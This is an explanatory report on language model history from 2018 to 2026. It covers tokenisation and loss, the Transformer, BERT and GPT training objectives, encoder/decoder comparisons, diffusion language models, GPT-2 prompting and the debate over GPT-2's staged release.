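# From BERT to Coding Agents: How Language Models Advanced from 2018 to 2026, and What the Pace Implies for Forecasts

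## What a language model is, and a chronology from 2018 to 2026

A language model is a computer program that assigns probabilities to text. Given the opening of a sentence, it computes how likely each possible next word is. Software can use the model to write whole documents by picking one of those words, adding it to the text and repeating the calculation. In October 2018 the leading language model was Google's BERT, which filled in missing words and needed further training for every new task. By November 2026 language models were running software projects. Anthropic's product page for Claude Fable 5.2, a model it released that month, describes work on loosely defined engineering problems that lasts for days and involves hundreds of subordinate agents.

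### Tokens, probabilities and the loss

A language model processes text as tokens, each of which is a word or a piece of a word. A vocabulary of whole words would be enormous and would still lack new names and typing errors, while single letters would make every text very long. A common compromise, byte-pair encoding, starts from single characters and repeatedly merges the neighbouring pair that occurs most often in a large sample of text. Frequent words become single tokens, and a rare word such as "untranslatable" might be split into "un", "translat" and "able". BERT had a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018). Companies now bill by the token, and Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens for Claude Fable 5.2.

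Given some text, a language model assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the text so far is "She poured the coffee into her". A model might give "cup" a probability of 0.50, "mug" 0.30 and "bag" 0.01, and spread the remaining 0.19 over thousands of other tokens. Training compares these probabilities with the token that actually came next. The training loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave that token. If the token is "cup", the loss is −ln 0.50, or 0.69. For "mug" it is 1.20, and for "bag" 4.61. A model that gave the correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero, and one that spread its probability evenly over 30,000 tokens would have a loss of 10.3 whichever token came next.

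The probability of a passage is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. Taking logarithms turns that product into a sum, so the losses of the tokens can be added. Three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.8 have a joint probability of 0.04. Their losses of 0.69, 2.30 and 0.22 add up to 3.22, which is −ln 0.04, and the average is 1.07 per token. Researchers often convert the average loss into "perplexity" by raising e to that power. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues report in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training* that OpenAI's first GPT model reached a perplexity of 18.4 on a collection of books. That corresponds to an average loss of about 2.9 per token, the same as if the model had spread its probability evenly over about 18 tokens at every step.

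The idea of modelling text with probabilities dates back to at least 1913, when the mathematician Andrey Markov counted by hand how often vowels and consonants followed one another in the first 20,000 letters of Pushkin's *Eugene Onegin*. The overview article *Language Models* treats this as the simplest case of the technique. Later systems counted short sequences of words, but 30,000 words can form 27 trillion three-word sequences. Nearly all of these are missing from any collection of text, so the counts provide no information about them. From about 2001, researchers began to replace the counts with neural networks, which compute the probabilities with a long formula. Each word enters the formula as a list of numbers. Words with similar uses can have similar lists, so what the network learns about one also applies to the other.

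A parameter is one of the adjustable numbers in that formula. Training usually starts from random values. The computer runs the model on a batch of text, works out the average loss, and calculates whether a small increase in each parameter would raise or lower that loss. It then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats the process with the next batch. The two versions of BERT had 110 million and 340 million parameters. Aalto University's *Rise of GPT and Open-Weight Models*, a chapter of an online course, lists OpenAI's first three GPT models at 117 million, 1.5 billion and 175 billion. OpenAI withheld the size of GPT-4. According to the chapter, parameter counts alone do not determine how well a model performs.

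### The Transformer

Nearly all the models in the chronology below use the Transformer, a design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. Most earlier neural language models were recurrent, meaning that they processed a text one token at a time and updated a running summary, stored as a list of numbers, with each token. Information from the start of a long text had to remain in that summary through hundreds of updates to affect the model's predictions near the end.

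The Transformer replaces the running summary with an operation called attention, which connects every token to every other directly. Each token begins as a vector, a list of 512 numbers in the standard version of 2017. From that vector the model computes three shorter ones, called the query, the key and the value, by multiplying it with matrices of parameters. To update one token, the model compares its query with the key of each token in the text: it multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the products, which gives a large score when the vectors point in similar directions. A function called softmax then turns the scores into weights by raising e to each score and dividing by the total. Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, become weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The output for the token is the average of all the values, with these weights. For a whole text at once, with the queries,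 keys and values stacked into matrices Q, K and V, the formula is

Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √dₖ) V

where dₖ is the length of a key, 64 in the standard version. The division is there because scores tend to grow with the length of the vectors. If the entries are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, the score has a variance of 64 and typically lies around 8 from zero. Softmax would then put almost all the weight on one token, and small changes in the parameters would hardly alter the result, which slows training. Dividing by √64 = 8 brings the typical score back to about 1.

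The model runs several such operations, called heads, in parallel, each with its own parameters. The standard Transformer had eight per layer. When Vaswani and colleagues examined a trained model, they found two heads that apparently linked pronouns to the things they stand for, which nobody had programmed them to do. For the word "its", these heads concentrated their weight on a few words. After attention, a small network processes each token separately, and these two steps form a layer. The original Transformer used six layers to process the input sentence and six to produce the output. Attention alone ignores word order, so the model also adds to each token's vector a set of numbers that encodes its position. At the end, another softmax converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

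The design suits parallel hardware. A recurrent network cannot start the calculation for the thousandth token until it has finished the first 999. Attention does not have to process tokens in order, and most of its work is matrix multiplication, which graphics processors (GPUs) carry out with thousands of operations at the same time. In training, the full text is available from the start, so the model can compute its predictions for all positions together. When the model is trained to predict the next token, a mask sets the weights on later tokens to zero so that it cannot copy the answer. The advantage shrinks when the model generates text, because each new token then depends on the previous one. Attention also compares every token with every other, so doubling the length of the text quadruples the number of query-key comparisons.

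Vaswani and colleagues tested the design on translation. Their larger model trained for three and a half days on eight GPUs and translated English into German better than any earlier published system, including combinations of several models.

### Pretraining, training compute and benchmarks

Pretraining is the first and general stage of training, in which a model learns to predict tokens in a large body of text. GPT-1 learned to predict the next token, and BERT learned to fill in hidden ones. The text itself contains the right answers, so pretraining needs no human labels and can use far more material. BERT's pretraining text came to 3.3 billion words, from books and the English Wikipedia. The second stage, called fine-tuning, is further training on labelled examples of a particular task. The labelled collections that Devlin and colleagues used to fine-tune BERT were far smaller, with 392,000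 examples in one of the larger ones and 2,500 in one of the smaller ones.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Vaswani and colleagues estimated the Transformer's by multiplying the training time, the number of GPUs and the speed that each GPU could sustain. Three and a half days (302,400 seconds) on eight GPUs, at 9.5 trillion operations a second each, comes to about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ operations. The best earlier system for English to German, a combination of several models, had taken about 7.7 × 10¹⁹ by the same kind of estimate. So the Transformer produced better translations with less than a third of the compute. Any account of why models improved should separate how much compute developers used from how much performance they got from each operation, because the two can change independently.

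A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule. GLUE, which researchers used to compare GPT-1 and BERT, is typical of its time. It combines short tests, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical, whether two questions mean the same thing, or whether one statement follows from another. A central server scores the submitted answers. A benchmark is saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it can't distinguish between them. *Language Models* notes that fine-tuned BERT surpassed human accuracy on some reading tests, but that this does not show that BERT understands language better than people do, because the result depends partly on how the test works.

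### A chronology

A list of public releases shows when people could use a capability, which may be months after a laboratory had it. Developers have often shown a model to some people before others could use it. When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it released only the smallest version, citing the risk of automated disinformation and spam. It released the full model on 5 November. In 2026, Anthropic first limited its new Mythos class of models to a handful of organisations, then released a version with more safeguards less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Developers may also drop a model before release. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but dropped it after internal tests found that it fell short of the company's safety and alignment standards, as Rojas (2026) reports in *OpenAI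 launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*.

GPT-1 dates from 11 June 2018, when OpenAI published *Improving language understanding with unsupervised learning* (2018). The newest models arrived close together, in late 2026. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. In *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (Axios, 2026), the company's president, Greg Brockman, suggests that the model may come to count as the arrival of artificial general intelligence, a term without an agreed definition that usually means AI able to do most intellectual work as well as people. Google opened Gemini 4 Argon to developers and consumers on 13 October (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Argon*, 2026). Anthropic, the company behind Claude, published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) on 9 November. Google followed on 10 November with a sister model to Argon, Gemini 4 Carbon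 (Kavukcuoglu, *Gemini 4 Carbon is now available*, 2026), and OpenAI's next release came on 17 November.

| Date | Model or product | What was new |
|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | GPT-1 (OpenAI) | A Transformer pretrained on books, then fine-tuned for each task |
| October 2018 | BERT (Google) | Pretraining with the text on both sides of a missing word |
| February 2019 | GPT-2 (OpenAI) | Coherent text over several paragraphs |
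| May 2020 | GPT-3 (OpenAI) | New tasks from a few examples in the prompt |
| June–August 2021 | Copilot (GitHub) and Codex (OpenAI) | Code suggestions inside a programmer's editor, from a model trained on code |
| November 2022 | ChatGPT (OpenAI) | A chat window that brought language models to the general public |
| March 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | Images as well as text as input |
| September 2024 | o1-preview (OpenAI) | The first widely available reasoning model, trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers |
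| January 2025 | R1 (DeepSeek, a Chinese company) | A strong reasoning model with parameters that anyone could download |
| February 2025 | Claude Code (Anthropic) | A coding agent that edits files and runs tests from a programmer's command line |
| May 2025 | Codex agent (OpenAI) | A coding agent that works in the background on remote computers, under the name of the 2021 model |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 (OpenAI) | Quick answers and longer reasoning in one product |
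| June 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | The first Mythos-class model for general use |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | A new model generation for complex professional work |
| October–November 2026 | Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon (Google) | Public access to the Gemini 4 generation |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | Days-long technical work, at a lower price than its predecessor |
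| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol (OpenAI) | One model for demanding projects and a cheaper one for everyday work |

The first widely used coding agents appeared less than seven years after BERT, and the models of late 2026 followed within another two. This report examines how changes in methods, the amount of computing and the software around the models turned a program that filled in missing words into one that can carry out a programming project. It also considers what the speed of the change implies about the years ahead.

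## Predicting hidden words and predicting the next word: BERT and the first GPT

GPT-1 and BERT, released four months apart in 2018, were both Transformers that learned from unlabelled text before being fine-tuned. Google made the smaller version of BERT the same size as GPT-1 so that the two could be compared. They differed mainly in their training objective, the quantity that pretraining reduces. GPT-1 learned to predict each token from the ones before it, while BERT learned to fill in hidden tokens using the text on both sides. BERT scored higher on the tests used at the time, but nearly all the language models of 2026 use GPT-1's objective.

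### Pretraining before GPT-1

ELMo, from earlier in 2018, consisted of two recurrent language models, one reading from left to right and the other from right to left. It joined the two models' vectors for each word, and researchers fed the result into another network designed for their task. Jeremy Howard and Sebastian Ruder's ULMFiT needed no second network, because they pretrained a recurrent language model and then fine-tuned the model itself to classify texts.

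GPT-1 applied the same two stages to a Transformer and to more kinds of task. Radford and colleagues tested how much the Transformer and pretraining each contributed. The complete system averaged 74.7 points over eight GLUE tasks. Replacing the Transformer with a recurrent network lowered the average by about 6 points, to 69.1, while keeping the Transformer but removing pretraining lowered it by about 15, to 59.9.

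### The two objectives

Write a text as a sequence of tokens x₁, x₂, …, x_T. The next-token objective adds up the loss for every token, given the tokens before it:

L_next = −∑ₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

The masked objective first picks a random set of positions M and alters the text there. It then counts the loss at those positions only:

L_masked = −∑_{i ∈ M} log p(xᵢ | x̃)

Here x̃ stands for the altered text. The sentence "The bank flooded after the river rose." has eight tokens, counting the full stop. With invented but plausible probabilities, the two objectives treat it as follows:

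| Objective | Text the model receives | Token to predict | Probability | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next-token | The | bank | 0.002 | 6.21 |
| Next-token | The bank | flooded | 0.0005 | 7.60 |
| Next-token | The bank flooded | after | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| Next-token | The bank flooded after | the | 0.3 | 1.20 |
| Next-token | The bank flooded after the | river | 0.1 | 2.30 |
| Next-token | The bank flooded after the river | rose | 0.04 | 3.22 |
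| Next-token | The bank flooded after the river rose | . | 0.3 | 1.20 |
| Masked | The ▢ flooded after the river rose. | bank | 0.05 | 3.00 |

The sentence gives a next-token model seven predictions to train on, but it gives the masked model only about one, because BERT selects 15% of the eight tokens for prediction. BERT has more information for that prediction, since the river and the flood both help to identify the missing word. The two kinds of loss are therefore not comparable. The smaller BERT reached a perplexity of 3.99 on its hidden tokens, against GPT-1's 18.4, but BERT's task was easier, and the two models also used different vocabularies and text.

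The seven next-token losses add up to 24.7, which is the negative logarithm of the probability of the whole sentence, given its first word. BERT's losses do not combine in this way, because it predicts each hidden token separately. In "She flew to ▢ ▢", the gaps might hold "New York" or "Los Angeles". A model that fills both gaps at once can assign a high probability to "New" in the first and "Angeles" in the second, and so produce "New Angeles".

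The objectives also call for different kinds of attention. A model that predicts the next token cannot attend to later tokens. Researchers call it a decoder, after the half of the original Transformer that wrote out the translation. BERT is an encoder, like the half that processed the input sentence, and each of its tokens can attend to all the others. If an encoder were trained to predict the next token, that token would leak into its neighbours' vectors and the task would become trivial. BERT's training avoids this by hiding some of the tokens.

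### BERT's training recipe

For each passage, BERT's training program chooses 15% of the tokens at random, or about 77 in a passage of 512. It replaces 80% of the chosen tokens with a mask token, replaces 10% with random tokens and leaves the other 10% unchanged. The model has to predict the original token at every chosen position, including the unchanged ones.

Devlin and colleagues introduced this rule because the mask token never occurs in fine-tuning. A model that predicted only at mask tokens might learn to form useful vectors only there. Under the 80/10/10 rule, any ordinary word might be a wrong one, so the model needs a good vector for every position. The rule made little difference to fine-tuned models. On MNLI, a test in which the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, BERT scored 84.2% with the rule and 84.3% when the program masked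 every chosen token. The rule helped more when the researchers kept BERT's parameters fixed and used its vectors to find names in text. BERT then scored 94.9 with the rule and 94.0 without it.

BERT was also trained on next-sentence prediction, an exercise meant to prepare it for tasks about pairs of sentences. Each example joined two stretches of text. Half the time the second stretch followed the first in the original text, and otherwise it came from a random place in the collection. BERT had to predict whether the second followed the first, and by the end of training it was right 97% to 98% of the time.

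The smaller BERT had 12 layers and 110 million parameters, and the larger had 24 layers and 340 million. Each trained for four days, the smaller on 16 of Google's TPU chips and the larger on 64. GPT-1 had trained on more than 7,000 unpublished books. About a quarter of BERT's training text came from similar books and the rest from Wikipedia. BERT and GPT-1 both trained for a million steps, but BERT processed 128,000 words at each step and GPT-1 only 32,000.

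Fine-tuning BERT requires only one new layer. Every input begins with a special token, and for classification the new layer turns that token's final vector into a probability for each label. For questions whose answer appears in a given passage, the new layer scores every token as a possible start and a possible end of the answer. Fine-tuning adjusts all the parameters, so every task ends up with its own copy of the model. Anyone starting from the pretrained model could reproduce any result in the paper in at most an hour on a single TPU.

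### The results of 2018 and 2019

On GLUE, the best score before GPT-1 was 68.9. GPT-1 raised it to 72.8 in June 2018, and the larger BERT raised it to 80.5 in October. Devlin and colleagues also give averages that leave out one faulty GLUE task. On that measure, GPT-1 scored 75.1, the smaller BERT 79.6 and the larger BERT 82.1. The smaller BERT was the same size as GPT-1 and still led it by 4.5 points, compared with 7 for the larger BERT. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training objective, because BERT was trained on about four times as much text as GPT-1, and from more varied sources.

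To separate the two, the researchers trained a left-to-right model on BERT's own data, at the size of the smaller BERT and with the same settings. They compared it with a masked model that, like the left-to-right one, had no next-sentence prediction:

| Test | Masked | Left to right |
|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? (MNLI) | 83.9 | 82.1 |
| Does this sentence answer the question? (QNLI) | 84.9 | 84.3 |
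| Do two sentences mean the same? (MRPC) | 86.5 | 77.5 |
| Is a film review positive? (SST-2) | 92.6 | 92.1 |
| Find the answer in a passage (SQuAD) | 87.9 | 77.8 |

The masked model was better on all five tests, but by less than two points on three of them. The gap on SQuAD was large because a left-to-right model has to decide whether a word begins the answer before it has read the rest of the sentence. Adding a recurrent layer on top that read in both directions raised the left-to-right model's SQuAD score to 84.9. Model size mattered at least as much as reading direction. Across six versions of BERT, accuracy on MNLI rose from 77.9% with 3 layers to 86.6% with 24.

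In *RoBERTa*, Liu, Ott and colleagues (2019) at Facebook AI and the University of Washington carefully repeated BERT's training. They kept the masked objective and the architecture of the larger BERT, but used bigger batches, ten times as much text and more training steps, and chose new tokens to mask each time a passage came up. They also dropped next-sentence prediction. Devlin and colleagues had found that BERT got worse without this exercise, but in the new experiments the model did as well or slightly better without it. Liu and colleagues suggest that the earlier test may have removed the exercise while still feeding the model pairs of text segments.

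On MNLI, the larger BERT had scored 86.6%. RoBERTa reached 89.0% when trained on a collection of text comparable to BERT's, 89.3% with additional text and 90.2% after the longest training. The first gain came partly from more training as well as better settings, because even that version of RoBERTa processed about three times as many training sequences as BERT. Liu and colleagues concluded that BERT was "significantly undertrained". A combination of RoBERTa models scored 88.5 on GLUE in July 2019, just ahead of the 88.4 of XLNet, a rival that predicted tokens one after another in a shuffled order. Within a year of BERT's release, more data and longer training had raised scores by about as much as BERT's change of objective had, and GLUE had less room left to show further gains.

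### Why developers chose next-token prediction

Most modern language models are autoregressive, meaning that they generate text one token at a time (Dieleman, 2026, *Continuous diffusion language models*). One reason for this choice is that a next-token model is trained on the same task it performs when generating text. BERT, by contrast, would need to be given the number of missing tokens in advance to generate text, and it was never trained on text that is mostly masked.

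A task that a model can answer in text also needs no new output layer. Radford and colleagues tested GPT-1 this way before any fine-tuning. They added the word "very" to a film review and compared the probabilities the model gave to "positive" and "negative" as the next word. Its performance on this and similar tests rose steadily during pretraining, and GPT-2 later took the idea much further.

Generating text also takes less computation with a decoder than with an encoder. Earlier tokens in a decoder can't attend to later ones, so their vectors stay the same as the text grows, and the software can store and reuse parts of the calculation. In an encoder, a new token changes the vectors of all the others.

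The other common argument is that next-token prediction learns more from the same text. A 512-token passage gives a next-token model 511 predictions to learn from, against about 77 for BERT. If every prediction taught a model equally much, BERT would need more than six times the text to learn the same amount. Devlin and colleagues found that the masked model improved only a little more slowly, and its accuracy on MNLI overtook that of the left-to-right model almost immediately. Developers can also raise the figure of 77 by masking more tokens.

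### Matched comparisons

For years nobody could tell which objective worked better in current models, because the decoders were larger and had been trained on far more text. Two studies in 2025 trained encoders and decoders under the same conditions.

Weller, Ricci and colleagues (2025), in *Seq vs Seq*, trained pairs of models, each with one encoder and one decoder, at six sizes from 17 million to 1 billion parameters. The two models in each pair had the same layers, training text and training schedule, and differed only in objective and attention. Most pairs trained on 2 trillion tokens, hundreds of times the size of BERT's training text. The researchers then trained each finished model further on the opposite objective to test whether a decoder could become a good encoder, and vice versa.

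| Model | MNLI | Average of ten generative tests |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder, 400 million | 91.3 | 48.2 |
| Decoder, 400 million | 88.2 | 53.1 |
| Encoder, 1 billion | 91.8 | 50.7 |
| Decoder, 1 billion | 89.9 | 59.0 |
| Decoder adapted to masking, 1 billion | 89.0 | 52.5 |
| Encoder adapted to next-token prediction, 1 billion | 90.5 | 52.2 |

The 400-million-parameter encoder beat the adapted 1-billion decoder at classification, 91.3 to 89.0, and the 400-million decoder beat the adapted 1-billion encoder at generation, 53.1 to 52.2. These results are less impressive than the model sizes suggest, because the researchers ran short of computing time and trained the 1-billion models on only a third of the text. The larger models therefore had no more training compute than the 400-million ones. In a fairer comparison, after training on the same 2 trillion tokens, the 150-million encoder scored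 89.2 on MNLI and the 400-million decoder scored 88.2.

The decoder's lead in generation grew with size, from about one point at 17 million parameters to eight at 1 billion. The average also covers different kinds of tasks. On multiple-choice science questions, the 400-million-parameter encoder scored slightly higher than the decoder, 35.6 to 33.6. On trivia questions, where the model has to write the answer, the encoder scored 6.4 and the decoder 18.3. The models were closer on search. The 400-million-parameter encoder led there too, but at 1 billion the adapted decoder nearly matched the encoder, 43.2 to 43.4.

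Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2025), in *Should We Still Pretrain Encoders with Masked Language Modeling?*, reached a different conclusion about adaptation. They trained 38 models of 210 million to 1 billion parameters, mostly on 100 billion tokens, and ran more than 15,000 fine-tuning experiments. Their results partly support the efficiency argument. On classification and question answering, next-token models led for roughly the first quarter of training, and on search they led for the first half. The masked models then caught up and mostly passed them. Next-token models never fell behind at labelling single words, for example as names of people or places.

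Training on both objectives worked best. With a fixed training budget, a model that spent the first quarter on next-token prediction and the rest on masking beat one that used masking throughout. In another experiment, the researchers gave the same additional masked training to two finished models, one trained on next-token prediction and the other on masking. The model that started with next-token prediction did much better on classification and matched the other on question answering and search.

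Weller and colleagues think that this is an effect of small data. They argue that the faster start of next-token training still matters after only 100 billion tokens, but would fade in a longer run. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues object that the larger study tested too few encoder tasks and did not vary the share of each objective. That share may explain much of the disagreement. Both groups gave their decoders of 400 to 600 million parameters around 50 billion tokens of masked training, but Gisserot-Boukhlef's group did so after 100 billion tokens of next-token training and Weller's after 2 trillion. Masking was therefore about a third of the training in one study and a fortieth in the other, and the larger share presumably changes a model more. Nobody has yet tested a large share of masking after trillions of tokens, which would settle the question. The studies agree that a model for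 classification benefits from training with attention in both directions, though neither tested models above 1 billion parameters.

### Diffusion models, which write by unmasking

Diffusion language models are a hard case for the claim that masked prediction cannot generate text. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, presented LLaDA, an 8-billion-parameter model from Renmin University of China and Ant Group. It trains much like BERT, with one important change. In place of a fixed 15%, the program draws a new masking rate t between 0 and 1 for every text and masks each token with probability t. The loss is

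L = −E[ (1/t) ∑ᵢ log p(xᵢ | x̃) ]

where the sum covers the masked tokens and E denotes the average over texts, masking rates and random choices of tokens. Dividing by t gives lightly and heavily masked texts about the same weight, as a text with t = 0.1 has only a tenth of its tokens in the sum. This average can never be lower than minus the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the text. Reducing it therefore pushes towards a proper probability model of whole texts, which BERT's objective does not do.

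To write an answer, LLaDA starts with nothing but masks. It predicts all the tokens at once, keeps the predictions it gave the highest probability, and masks the rest again for the next step. If it writes an eight-token answer in four steps, two tokens are in place after the first step, four after the second, and so on. Once "New" is in place, the model can use it to predict "York". Using more steps improves the text but takes longer.

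LLaDA trained on 2.3 trillion tokens and scored 65.9 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. Meta's next-token model LLaMA3 8B, trained on 15 trillion tokens, scored 65.4. On a set of hard reasoning tasks, LLaDA scored 49.8 and LLaMA3 scored 57.6. LLaDA beat OpenAI's GPT-4o at supplying the preceding line of a poem, a task on which left-to-right models are weak. A successor, iLLaDA, trained on 12 trillion tokens. *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (Nie, Min and colleagues, 2026) reports that iLLaDA averaged 63.9 before fine-tuning, against 63.3 for Qwen2.5 7B, a next-token model from 2024. After fine-tuning, iLLaDA scored 67.1 and Qwen scored 77.1. Nie, Min and colleagues attribute most of that gap to reinforcement learning, which Qwen had and iLLaDA lacked, but they had no closely matched next-token model to test this. *LLaDA2.0* (Bie, Cao and colleagues,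 2025) scaled the approach to 100 billion parameters.

So masked prediction can produce a capable general model, but it takes more compute. An early study by Nie and others found that masked diffusion needed 16 times the compute of next-token training to reach the same likelihood. *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) substantially lowers that figure. It also cites a finding that when text is scarce and training repeats it many times, masked diffusion eventually overtakes next-token prediction, probably because each repetition hides different words and so gives the model something new to predict.

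Developers often make a diffusion model by converting a finished next-token model, because pretraining a new one is prohibitively expensive (*DiffusionGemma Technical Report*, 2026). Google converted its Gemma 4 model into DiffusionGemma, which O'Donoghue and Flennerhag (2026) announced in *DiffusionGemma* as up to four times faster. The speed comes from producing several tokens in each pass through the model. *DiCALM* (2026) describes converting two small next-token models, which became about 1.4 times as fast and largely kept their quality.

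Another method leaves the next-token model unchanged and adds a small set of diffusion parameters, which draft several tokens at a time from the original model's probabilities (Liu, 2026, *Unlocking Lossless Speedups in LLMs via Discrete Diffusion*). The resulting system runs up to three times as fast. With 8 billion parameters, it outperformed both the 26-billion-parameter DiffusionGemma and Mercury 2, a commercial diffusion model, on every test the researchers ran of tool use, coding and long texts. *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model* (2026) still treats it as an open question whether diffusion can make models more capable as well as faster.

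### How far GPT replaced BERT

GPT replaced BERT in the sense that developers put their largest training runs into decoders. Comparisons at equal size and with equal data favor decoders for writing text, especially as models grow. But next-token prediction did not turn out to be the better way to learn in general, since encoders are still better at classification in such comparisons. People also still use encoders. Weller and colleagues count 90 million downloads of the smaller BERT in March 2025 alone, more than six years after its release.

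Adapted decoders lead the rankings for text search and similar tasks, but those decoders have 7 billion parameters or more, and there are hardly any encoders of that size to compare them with. Weller and colleagues expect that an encoder with 3 billion parameters would beat them. That is a guess until someone pays to train one, and developers have had little reason to, because a large decoder can classify text fairly well and also write it.

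## One model for many tasks: GPT-2, GPT-3 and prompting

A company that wanted BERT to sort complaints, compare contracts and find answers in manuals had to collect a set of labelled examples and keep a fine-tuned copy of the model for each task. GPT-2 (2019) and GPT-3 (2020) kept GPT-1's objective and most of its design, but OpenAI tested them without fine-tuning. Researchers wrote the task into the model's input, called the prompt, and let the model continue the text.

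### Three ways to make a model translate

Suppose someone wants to fine-tune a next-token model to translate English into French. They first need thousands of sentence pairs, such as "The cat is asleep" and "Le chat dort". A program then trains the model to predict the French sentence in each pair after the English one. This produces a new set of parameters, specialised in translation.

In zero-shot prompting, the user describes the task without giving examples. The prompt might be "Translate English to French: The house is small =", and the model continues with tokens it gives a high probability, ideally "La maison est petite". In few-shot prompting, the user puts solved examples before the new sentence: "The cat is asleep = Le chat dort. I am hungry = J'ai faim. The house is small =". The examples make a French sentence the natural continuation, even without an instruction. Doing a task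 from examples in the prompt is called in-context learning.

Write x for the English sentence, y for the French one and θ for the pretrained parameters:

| Method | Solved examples | Parameters | Probability the model computes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | Thousands or more, used in training | Changed to θ′ | p(y given x; θ′) |
| Zero-shot prompting | None | Unchanged | p(y given instruction, x; θ) |
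| Few-shot prompting | Usually 10 to 100, in the prompt | Unchanged | p(y given examples, x; θ) |

The examples in a prompt affect the answer through attention but don't change the parameters θ, so the next user has to supply them again.

### GPT-2 and the tasks hidden in web text

Radford, Wu and colleagues argued in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* that ordinary text already contains demonstrations of many tasks. One page in GPT-2's training data gives the French phrase "Brevet Sans Garantie Du Gouvernement" and then its English translation, "Patented without government warranty". A model that can translate some French will predict the English words better, so training rewards it for learning to translate, although nobody labelled the page as a translation.

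Training on translation alone counts only the loss on the translated words. Pretraining includes that loss because it counts every word, so a model that predicted all text as well as possible would also translate as well as possible. Real training stops far short of that point. In preliminary experiments, sufficiently large models did learn tasks this way, but much more slowly than with explicit supervision.

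Radford and colleagues needed text that was varied and reasonably well written. Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, was varied, but much of it was unintelligible. They instead used people's recommendations as a filter, collecting pages linked from posts on the discussion site Reddit that had earned at least three "karma", the site's measure of approval. This produced 45 million links. After removing duplicates and doing some cleaning, they had about 8 million documents containing 40 gigabytes of text, which they called WebText. They left out Wikipedia because many test sets draw on it.

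OpenAI trained four models, ranging from 117 million parameters, the size of GPT-1, to 1.5 billion. The largest, GPT-2, had 48 layers and could take in 1,024 tokens at a time, twice as many as GPT-1. Its tokens were built from bytes, the units in which computers store text, so it could process any string of characters.

GPT-2 performed best at language modelling, the task it was trained on. It beat the best earlier results on seven of eight datasets for this task, without training on any of them. The exception was a dataset whose makers had shuffled the sentences, so a model couldn't use earlier sentences to predict later ones. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, GPT-2 cut perplexity from 99.8 to 8.6.

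GPT-2's results on other tasks were mixed. CoQA tests whether a system can answer a series of questions about a document, and the F1 score measures how much the words in its answers overlap with those in people's answers. GPT-2 scored 55, which matched or beat three of four baseline systems trained on more than 127,000 questions and answers. People score 89, and a fine-tuned BERT system came close. GPT-2 also used shortcuts, such as answering a "who" question with any name from the document.

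The researchers got GPT-2 to summarize news articles by adding "TL;DR:", internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read". The summaries scored 21.4 on a measure of word overlap with human summaries. Three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0, and its first three sentences scored 31.6. Without "TL;DR:", GPT-2's score fell to 15.0, so the prompt changed what the model wrote, though the summaries were still poor. On BLEU, a 100-point measure of overlap with human translations, GPT-2 scored 5 from English into French and 11.5 from French into English. The best system at the time that had learned without paired sentences scored 33.5 from French into English. GPT-2's 11.5 still surprised the researchers, because they had tried to remove all non-English pages from the training data and had left only 10 megabytes of French.

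GPT-2 answered 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly, while systems that could look up documents answered 30% to 50%. Alec Radford tried 100 of the questions and got 14 right. The smallest of the four GPT-2 models got less than 1%, and scores on most tasks rose steadily with size. The paper concludes that GPT-2's performance without fine-tuning was "still far from use-able", but the trend with size gave OpenAI a reason to build a larger model.

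### The staged release of GPT-2

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 but withheld the full model, the training code and the data. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists disinformation, spam, impersonation, automated abuse and phishing among the possible misuses. OpenAI knew that other groups could reproduce the work, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give researchers time to discuss the consequences.

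The digital rights group EFF objected that OpenAI had shown GPT-2 to journalists before academics and had published a list of dangers without a rigorous assessment of any. It also rejected the phrase "responsible disclosure", which OpenAI had borrowed from computer security, where it means keeping a flaw secret until the manufacturer has repaired it. No manufacturer could repair the public's susceptibility to fake text. Hugh Zhang (2019), in The Gradient's *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, compared GPT-2 to Photoshop. Faked photographs lost much of their power once everyone knew how easy they were to make, and Zhang expected the same of faked text. A reply in the same magazine, *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*, disputed the assumption that access to AI is good in itself.

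OpenAI then decided to release larger versions in stages, leaving time to study each. According to MIT Technology Review, the February model was 8% of the full size and the next, in May, was about a quarter. A version half the full size followed in August. By then OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how two master's students with no experience in language modelling published their own version using about $50,000 of cloud computing. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) had estimated in February that replicating GPT-2 would cost $50,000 to $100,000.

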